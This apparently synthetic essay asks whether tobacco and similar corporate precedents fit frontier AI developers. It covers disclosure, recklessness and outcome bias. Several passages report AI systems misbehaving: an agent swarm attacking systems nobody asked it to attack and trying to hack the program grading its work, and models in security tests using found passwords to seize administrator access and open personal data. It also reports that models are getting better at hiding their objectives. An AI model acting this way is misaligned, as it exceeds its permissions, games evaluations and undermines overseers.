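# Where corporate hazard precedents fail as analogies for frontier AI developers

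## The corporate precedents and the verdict they support

A corporate hazard precedent is a past case in which a company exposed people to a serious danger it knew or should have known about, and which people now use to help judge a present case. The familiar ones are cigarettes, asbestos, leaded gasoline, PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) and the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end crash. Critics apply these precedents to frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some executives at those companies make the comparison themselves.

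The argument is that the older firms acted wrongly, AI developers resemble them, and AI developers therefore act wrongly too. How far it applies to AI developers depends on what the older firms did wrong. The record is fullest for tobacco, because a federal court spent nine months hearing evidence on what the companies did.

### The tobacco record

Scientists suspected that cigarettes were harmful well before the industry organised a response. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to the 2024 review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan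 a response. John W. Hill, who led the firm, persuaded them to fund research rather than shun it, because research could also create doubt. The meeting led to the creation of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

On 4 January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. *TIRC Announced*, a document in an archive of industry papers, reproduces the text. The sponsors wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the authorities did not agree on the cause. They said that they believed their products were harmless and that they placed people's health above every other business consideration.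 They promised to pay for research under a scientist of national repute.

Some of this was true. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), which eventually decided the matter, Gladys Kessler found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus, which came with the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. Kessler also found that the companies recognised the link between smoking and disease in internal documents while denying it in public. They had already documented a large number of known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when the Frank Statement appeared, according to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the government's brief to the Supreme Court. So the deception lay mainly in the difference between what the firms told smokers and what they told one another, rather than in calling the science unsettled.

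That distance grew over the following decades, as the companies came to understand the toxicity and addictiveness of cigarettes better than the public or the health authorities did. For more than forty years they kept calling the matter an open question. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Company lawyers directed research programmes designed to produce favourable results, and the companies cited the findings without mentioning who had paid for them. They spent over $600 million on the Tobacco Institute, which represented them jointly in public. One of the institute's internal papers conceded that its basic position might be "subject to a finding" that it was false or misleading.

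The states acted against the companies first. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) puts the required payments over the first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion. The agreement also dissolved three industry research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of the industry's presence at scientific events. An appeals court later concluded that the companies began to evade the agreement's prohibitions almost at once.

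The federal government filed its own suit in September 1999, and the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* gives the chronology. The judge dismissed the claims for past medical spending but allowed those under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a statute best known from cases against organised crime. After a trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, the court ruled in August 2006 that the companies had knowingly run a scheme to defraud smokers for more than fifty years. The court of appeals upheld the liability findings in all significant respects in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2010. On appeal, the companies made legal arguments but challenged none of the findings of fact.

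The government lost on some points. Liggett, the smallest defendant, escaped liability, and the judge found too little proof that the firms had deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The judgment is also narrower than the lesson people usually draw from it. The court condemned fraud without holding that selling cigarettes is wrong, and a company that had told its customers everything it knew would not have lost this case.

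Other industries left similar records. In 1935 letters, the president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan and a lawyer for its competitor Johns-Manville agreed that it was in their interest for asbestosis, the lung disease asbestos causes, to get as little publicity as possible. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

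### Six premises

The usual verdict on these firms rests on six premises:

1. The firm knew of the danger.
2. It hid what it knew.
3. People suffered harm.
4. The benefit did not justify the harm.
5. The firm could have avoided the danger.
6. The victims had not agreed to it.

In this list, "knowledge" means something less than certainty. The cigarette companies did not face a scientific consensus in 1954, but they had strong warning signs in their own files, and nearly everyone who has judged them since has thought that was enough.

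Concealing a hazard is wrong in itself, and it also undermines consent. A smoker who hears that it is an open question whether smoking is harmful has not agreed to the risk that the company privately believes in. Consent was also weak in the tobacco case because nicotine is addictive, most of the new smokers the companies recruited were under 18, and people who breathed other people's smoke had not chosen the risk.

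The Frank Statement did cite a benefit of tobacco, which it said had given people "solace, relaxation, and enjoyment" for three centuries. Few people now think this outweighs the amount of lung cancer cigarettes have caused.

Avoidability is the vaguest of the six. The court found it unproved that the firms could have sold a safer cigarette and chose not to. But they plainly could have warned their customers or stopped recruiting teenagers, and the verdict requires only that kind of avoidability.

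I do not think most people's judgment of the tobacco companies requires every item on the list to be true.

 

People who believe adults should be free to smoke will blame cigarette companies for concealing the dangers. Those who believe nobody should sell a product that kills its users in ordinary use will condemn even a cigarette company that is frank about them. A difference in candour between cigarette companies and another industry may therefore decide whether the first group applies the same verdict to that industry, but may hardly matter to the second.

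### How argument by analogy works

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) sets out the standard form of an argument by analogy. A source, which people already understand, resembles a target, which they want to learn about, in certain known respects. Because the source also has a further feature, people infer that the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source is the tobacco industry, the target is frontier AI development, and the further feature is blame. The resemblances support the conclusion but never make it certain.

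Bartha argues that we can't measure that support by counting resemblances and subtracting differences, because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion. Tobacco grows in fields and AI models run in data centres, but that difference affects nobody's view of either industry. Counting can even give the wrong answer. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But the argument for life is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life less likely.

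Bartha's own proposal, the articulation model, requires the arguer to first say what connects the known resemblances to the further feature in the source. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. For tobacco, the arguer must say why those facts about the companies made them blameworthy, which the six premises attempt to do. The arguer then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target, which Bartha calls the potential for generalization. This potential is missing if the target lacks something the connection depends on, and such a gap is a critical disanalogy.

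For example, in 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer made ill by a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Part of the reasoning was that the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repairs caused a lift to collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and even knew about the defects. The lift and the crane are about equally unlike a bottle of ginger beer, so the difference that counted was the chance to inspect.

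When a verdict has several premises, a disanalogy (a difference that bears on whether the verdict carries over) can defeat it, leave it supported by other premises, or strengthen it.

Suppose a man lends his neighbour a ladder to trim a hedge. He knows a rung is cracked but says nothing, and the neighbour falls and breaks a wrist. The lender is to blame. If the crack had instead been deep inside the wood, where no ordinary check would have found it, the neighbour would still have fallen, but the lender would not be to blame, because he neither knew nor should have known about the crack.

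In another version, the ladder's owner is a builder who tells an apprentice about the cracked rung but orders the apprentice up anyway, even though there is a sound ladder in the van. The builder has hidden nothing but is still to blame, because the danger was easy to avoid and an apprentice under orders has not freely accepted it.

In a last version, the lender keeps quiet about the crack, as in the original story, but the neighbour wants the ladder to reach a third-floor gutter instead of a hedge. The greater height makes the silence worse, so a defender who pointed out this difference would be correct but would weaken the lender's defence.

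A single difference can also affect several premises at once. A firm that openly admits a danger can't be accused of concealing it, but the admission is good evidence that the firm knew about it.

### The comparison with AI

In a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them, The Guardian reported. He also named misuse and loss of control among Anthropic's worries, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei was uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions, and that he called for regulation. Some in Silicon Valley accuse him of overstating the risks to help Anthropic's business,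 a charge nobody brought against the cigarette makers.

Amodei warned that AI companies would be like tobacco companies if they stayed silent about the danger. The comparison relies on tobacco companies having known about an avoidable harm and concealed it. It doesn't address how to judge a company that talks freely about the danger and keeps building.

The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024 and which was published in June 2025, uses the precedents differently. It draws from tobacco the lesson that companies should have to disclose what they know about risk, and from the oil companies' climate research the lesson that outsiders should check what companies say. It expressly disclaims any suggestion that AI development follows the same trajectory or incentives as those industries, or that AI firms share their motives. It notes that many AI companies have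 acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks, though only time will show whether real accountability follows.

This denial does little to weaken Bommasani and colleagues' argument in the California report, because their conclusion is modest. An argument for compulsory disclosure requires a company that knows more about its product than anyone else and has a financial stake in it. AI developers meet both conditions whatever their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a common guideline that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker. A critic who says that AI developers already deserve the blame that cigarette companies deserve is making a much stronger claim, for which differences in motive and conduct matter a great deal.

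The nature of the danger does too. The two main catastrophic risks are misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks, and loss of control, in which a system does harm while acting outside its operators' control. The worst outcome that people fear from either is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In June 2025 the California report, following an international panel of experts, described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing. Some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. Firmer evidence on hacking came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by China had used its model Claude to spy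 on foreign governments and companies.

All six premises need to be re-examined for AI developers. Knowledge seems to carry over, although these firms know only that a catastrophe might happen, and anyone judging them later will find it hard to ignore whether it did. Concealment is doubtful where executives discuss the danger on television. The catastrophic harm has not occurred. The benefit could include cures for most cancers, if Amodei's hopes prove right, and the loss could be irreparable. Avoidability is harder to establish when the same capability makes a system both useful and dangerous, and when a less careful rival might build it anyway. Consent looks weaker than it was for smokers, because most of the people at risk, like those who breathed the lead from other people's gasoline, are exposed whether or not they buy the product.

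## Admitting the danger instead of denying it

AI developers look least like cigarette companies on concealment, out of the six premises. Tobacco executives paid for an advertisement saying they believed their products were harmless. Almost seventy years later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

### The record of admission

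The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presents a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement of the release, reported that executives from Microsoft and Google had also signed, but none from Meta. The signatories did not say how large the risk was, who was creating it, or what they would do about it.

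Amodei (2026) later went into much more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as serious risks and called building AI too fast "reckless". He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents of the same kind had happened across the industry,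 including at Anthropic.

He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access without waiting for anyone else.

In October 2026 the company repeated some of these warnings to investors in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result, and that the whole insurance industry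 might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The risk factors fill about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages. They contain nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Length is a poor measure of candour, though, since lawyers put everything they can think of into a prospectus. After a close reading, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". The filing may still be extraordinary for a prospectus, but it is mild compared with the statements of Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

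Other companies have said less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compares nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), including on how openly they and their leaders discuss extreme risks. In the previous edition, the institute found that Meta and its leadership rarely addressed them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". By mid-2026, the institute saw more emphasis on catastrophic risks at Meta, after its AI division changed leadership and the company revised its safety framework.

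The institute found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shares nothing publicly about extreme risks, though Musk himself has been raising them since 2014 and told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". At Google, Hassabis regularly discusses extreme risks in interviews, but the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. The claim that AI developers admit the danger therefore applies mostly to Anthropic and a handful of executives elsewhere.

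### Deception, exposure and obstruction

The tobacco companies deceived the public about a danger, exposed people to it, and tried to keep governments from acting on it. A company can commit any one of these wrongs without the others.

Admitting the danger avoids deception if what a company says in public matches what its people believe in private. At Anthropic, public statements and private beliefs appear fairly close. When a researcher resigned in September 2026, accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives", a colleague put the odds of extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). That is consistent with the range Amodei gives in public. The tobacco files showed no such match between public statements and private beliefs. But a company that admits the danger can still mislead people about how soon it expects harm or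 how well it has prepared. David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, complained that AI executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

Admitting a danger does not by itself change people's exposure to it. An honest label on cigarettes leaves the smoke the same, and it matters only because it gives smokers a reason to stop.

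Claims that the companies obstructed regulation need their own evidence. The Future of Life Institute recorded the companies' positions on several bills, including SB 1047, which would have required safety measures such as outside evaluations and incident reporting; SB 53, which requires developers to be more transparent; and SB 315, a safety bill for frontier AI.

| Company | California SB 1047 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
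|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | Endorsed |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Google's trade group opposed | Google's trade group opposed |
| Meta | Lobbied against | No public position | Trade group opposed |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public position | No public position |

An AI developer's candour about danger is clearly a poor guide to whether it will support regulation. In 2023, Altman signed the extinction statement and asked senators for a licensing system, while OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. By 2025, Altman was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded a political group that has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation, including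 safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups. Musk, whose company publishes nothing about extreme risks, backed SB 1047.

A company can have legitimate reasons to oppose a bill. OpenAI openly argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, which is a reasonable view. The cigarette companies, by contrast, resisted regulation by misrepresenting the evidence. Still, if a company keeps calling for regulation while opposing specific proposals, people have less and less reason to believe it wants regulation.

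### Does admitting the danger make it worse?

Some critics use the idea of recklessness to argue that candour counts against AI developers. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The version published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2025) states that the person must be aware of the risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Recklessness* adds that the disregard must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

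Awareness is often the hardest of these elements to prove. Government lawyers needed the tobacco companies' internal papers to show what the firms knew, whereas lawyers acting against an AI developer could quote its chief executive's essays. The argument can also be made on moral grounds, without a court, as in the Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*.

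An admission can also help show that the risk is substantial. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a 17% chance of death, which falls in the middle of Amodei's range. However, that range covers AI as a whole, and judging Anthropic depends on how much risk the company adds.

Admitting a risk doesn't settle whether it is unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Model Penal Code's drafter, who explained that someone pursuing a proper purpose, such as surgery, may knowingly create even a substantial risk without being reckless. By contrast, a commentary from the Australian Attorney-General's Department reports the view that any risk beyond a "bare logical possibility" counts as substantial when the conduct has no redeeming social value. The case against a developer that admits the danger therefore depends heavily on what the technology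 is good for.

Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticises definitions like these for conflating the question of which risks the law forbids with the question of when a person who ignored such a risk deserves punishment. The criticism fits the AI case well because an admission helps to show whether a person deserves punishment, but it can't establish whether a company may train a more capable model.

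A developer can also deny that it *disregards* the risk and point to its spending on safety. Amodei has made that defence harder to use. If building too fast is reckless, and companies must slow down, it seems to follow that they are now building recklessly or are about to. He answers that stopping would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, which is an argument about competition between developers rather than candour.

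A developer that admits the danger is more blameworthy than one that had no way of knowing about it, but no more blameworthy than one that knows and keeps quiet, because the silent developer is equally aware and also deceives people. Knowing about the danger makes the conduct worse, and the admission is only evidence of that knowledge. Treating the admission itself as an offence would mostly encourage companies to write less down.

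The recklessness argument is also, oddly, weaker against companies that dismiss the danger. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has argued that talk of existential risk is ill-defined and has little scientific evidence behind it. If he believes that, he isn't reckless about extinction, even if his company builds exactly what Anthropic builds. He could still be negligent, since people can be to blame for overlooking a risk they should have noticed, and his competitors have been describing this one for years.

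### What a warning is worth to people who cannot opt out

The main benefit of an honest warning is that it allows people to protect themselves and governments to act. If the 1954 advertisement had told readers what the tobacco companies' own files contained, some would have quit smoking and others would never have started.

A warning about AI gives most people no comparable way to protect themselves. They can't avoid an engineered pandemic by not using chatbots. Hearing a warning is also different from agreeing to the risk. Suppose a man tells his neighbours that he plans to burn rubbish in his garden on windy days. The warning helps them because they can complain to the council before a fire spreads, but they haven't given him permission. If he then persuades the council to drop its rules on bonfires, the warning is of almost no use to them.

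For people who cannot opt out, then, the value of a warning depends on what governments do with it, and on whether the company that gave it lets them act on it. Governments have reacted somewhat. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in September 2023. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. According to the Future of Life Institute, leaders were by then alarmed by what such systems had already done, rather than by what they might one day do. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and written working attacks on them. Such evidence seems to have moved officials further than a general warning could.

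### An experiment on disclosure

Some evidence suggests that disclosure can leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines what happens when advisers reveal a conflict of interest. Cain gives the details in a dissertation of the same title.

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and asked some of them, the estimators, to guess the value of the coins in six jars. The jars held between $10 and $30, with an average of $18.16. Estimators saw each jar from about three feet away for about ten seconds, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, examined the jars closely and gave the estimators a suggested value in writing.

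In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and a note under the suggestion disclosed this incentive in only one of them.

| Average | Shared interest, disclosed | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
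| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Conflicted advisers inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over their private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed, and by $7.10 when a note disclosed it. Estimators who read the note discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. The increase in their errors was statistically significant, while the changes in pay fell just short of significance.

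Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the inflation. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who "has been warned", which the researchers call moral licensing.

In the first experiment, students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators towards the truth. In a second experiment, 261 people estimated local house prices, which they judged more accurately. Disclosure again made the advice worse. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 on average without disclosure and $255,394 with it, while advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000.

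Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when people receiving advice get feedback or can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They say most real advisers with conflicts of interest are sincere and don't know they are biased. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested disclosure with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

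Only part of this transfers to AI developers. The students disclosed how they were paid, whereas an AI company that warns of extinction is disclosing a hazard. The nearest match is in Anthropic's prospectus, where, Mills reports, the company acknowledges that its success depends on building the best models and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Estimators could also ignore the advice, but people exposed to a dangerous AI system can't reduce their exposure by being sceptical.

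Moral licensing is the idea most likely to carry over to AI developers. A company that has told everyone about the danger may feel that it has done its duty and can keep building. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's public warnings sharpened while its own commitments weakened. In February 2026 the company replaced binding promises, including one about pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it did not commit to following alone. Either moral licensing or pressure from competitors could explain this pattern, and there is no control group to tell them apart. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that admitting a danger makes a company more careful, but it is weak evidence that any particular company has become less careful.

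### The dispute over motive

Others doubt that the warnings are honest. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives draw attention to speculative future catastrophes to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make it seem that only the technology's makers can control it. The article's best evidence is that Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and none of them observed one. Kayser-Bril also says that the nuclear industry, which really does carry a risk of catastrophe, has always minimised it.

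In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, that the plot would be a stupid one, and that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote. The last point is the easiest to check. Amodei took part in a long debate about AI destroying humanity in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he described his fear of an arms race in which developers neglect safety. Some employees have also given up large sums to raise the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

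Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented the fear to sell software. It is less effective against a milder version of Kayser-Bril's claim, because an executive can sincerely believe a warning and still find it useful, and the warning can distract legislators from present harms regardless of intent.

The accusations about motive also conflict. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies talk about extinction to escape regulation. Mensch, who runs a competing company, thinks they do it to obtain regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. Different companies may have different motives, but the same warning is poor evidence for both motives.

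A critic who compares AI executives to tobacco executives can't consistently accuse the same person of both deception and recklessness about the same risk. If executives don't believe their own warnings, they are deceiving the public, though by exaggerating a danger instead of hiding it. But then they aren't aware of a serious risk of extinction, so they can't be reckless about it. If they do believe the warnings, the critic can still accuse them of recklessness, but not of deception.

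### Warning and conduct

In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by a large group of academics, lawyers, campaigners and technologists, made a charge that avoids this difficulty. It points out that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The statement accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls the company's attempt to amass power reckless.

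The Center for AI Safety, which released the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, was also behind this one. The signatories include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who signed the 2023 statement, also signed this one, as did Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can all sign, because the complaint is that Anthropic doesn't act on what it says it believes.

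Some of the details are better supported than others. The claim that Anthropic is racing is supported by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, which is that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" seems unfair because it published the new policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges. The accusation of self-serving lobbying is hard to assess without knowing which laws the signatories mean. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, which would bind it along with its competitors.

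The statement adds a second kind of deception to the tobacco comparison. A company can be truthful about the danger of its technology but misleading about how carefully it handles that danger. If customers and recruits choose Anthropic because they think it would stop when things became unsafe, and it no longer promises to, then its candour about the risk of extinction doesn't clear it of deception.

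However, a company accused of inconsistency can also become consistent by withdrawing its warnings. A developer that built the same models but said nothing about extinction would escape this criticism, and the public would be no safer.

### General warnings and specific disclosures

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all admissions as alike. "AI could cause human extinction" is a general warning, from which a regulator cannot learn which model is dangerous, what it did, or which safeguard failed. The cigarette companies' most important secrets were specific, such as their list of carcinogens in the smoke. If they had announced in 1954 that all products carry some risk but kept that list secret, few people would now consider them honest.

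Anthropic's prospectus includes both a general warning about risks to humanity and an account of specific incidents. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. An outside investigator with enough access could check that claim, but not a statement that AI might end civilisation.

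Other disclosures are less detailed. The Future of Life Institute found no commitment by xAI or Mistral to notify governments of serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share information about threats, announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had taken part or what kinds of incident they had reported. Employees are another source of specific facts. The institute scored the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies out of ten, giving Anthropic 5.7, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. It also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

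Companies have a fair objection to publishing everything. A trade group representing Google opposed SB 53 partly because, it argued, the bill's reporting rules could expose trade secrets or magnify security weaknesses, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker. That is a reason to give some details only to regulators or embedded evaluators, not to withhold them from everyone. A regulator would learn more from a company's full record of failed tests, even if the company never mentioned extinction, than from ninety pages of warnings without results.

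## Judging with hindsight: outcome bias and moral luck

Tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline and the Pinto became precedents because they ended badly. Few people collect cases in which a company ignored an alarming report and the product turned out to be harmless, although there must be many. The famous cases are therefore a sample selected by outcome, which affects both what they seem to teach about corporate risk and how harshly people judge the firms involved.

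### Cases picked by how they ended

Whether a risk is justified depends on what people could know before the outcome: how likely and how severe the harm was, what the benefit was, and how burdensome a precaution would have been. The outcome also depends on luck, so it can be disastrous after a sensible decision or good after a stupid one.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified risk** | A surgeon recommends a sensible operation and the patient recovers | The surgeon recommends the same operation and the patient dies |
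| **Unjustified risk** | A factory skips its boiler inspections and nothing happens | A factory skips its boiler inspections and the boiler kills three workers |

Corporate hazard precedents all come from cases with bad outcomes. Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), say that trials similarly examine only cases where a company took too few precautions and harm followed. But they assume too much, because the jury has to decide whether the precautions were too few, and at the start of a trial people know only that somebody got hurt.

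Suppose 100 companies each receive an internal memo warning that a product may be deadly, and five of the warnings prove right. Lawyers and historians will find those five memos, and their readers will conclude that such warnings are nearly always correct, when 95% were false alarms. Ignoring a 5% chance of killing customers may still be inexcusable, but that argument doesn't depend on the warnings usually being right.

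Reckless gambles that succeed are also mostly missing from the record of precedents. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. The first atomic bomb test is one of the few such gambles that people still discuss. Physicists carried it out after considering whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

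### What knowing the outcome does to judgment

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make once they know the outcome of an event. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable the event was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge equally risky decisions differently because their results differed.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, reports the classic experiment on hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible endings. One group estimated how likely each ending was. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that gave one ending as the true one, a different ending for each group, so most of these students read something false.

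Students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. The Gurkas' chances rose from 21% to 38% when students read that the Gurkas had won. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, those who read that an outcome had happened rated it likelier, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Measured in odds, the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, which is worrying for anyone who has to judge a rare catastrophe.

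In a second experiment, asking students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened hardly reduced the difference, which still averaged 9.2 points.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students read in the passage that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. An old warning in a company's files can similarly seem more important after an accident.

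Replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication register entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures, though both failures may come from the same Brazilian project. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The effect probably exists, but its size seems to vary a lot with the people and the material.

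Baron and Hershey studied outcome bias by asking 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of +0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

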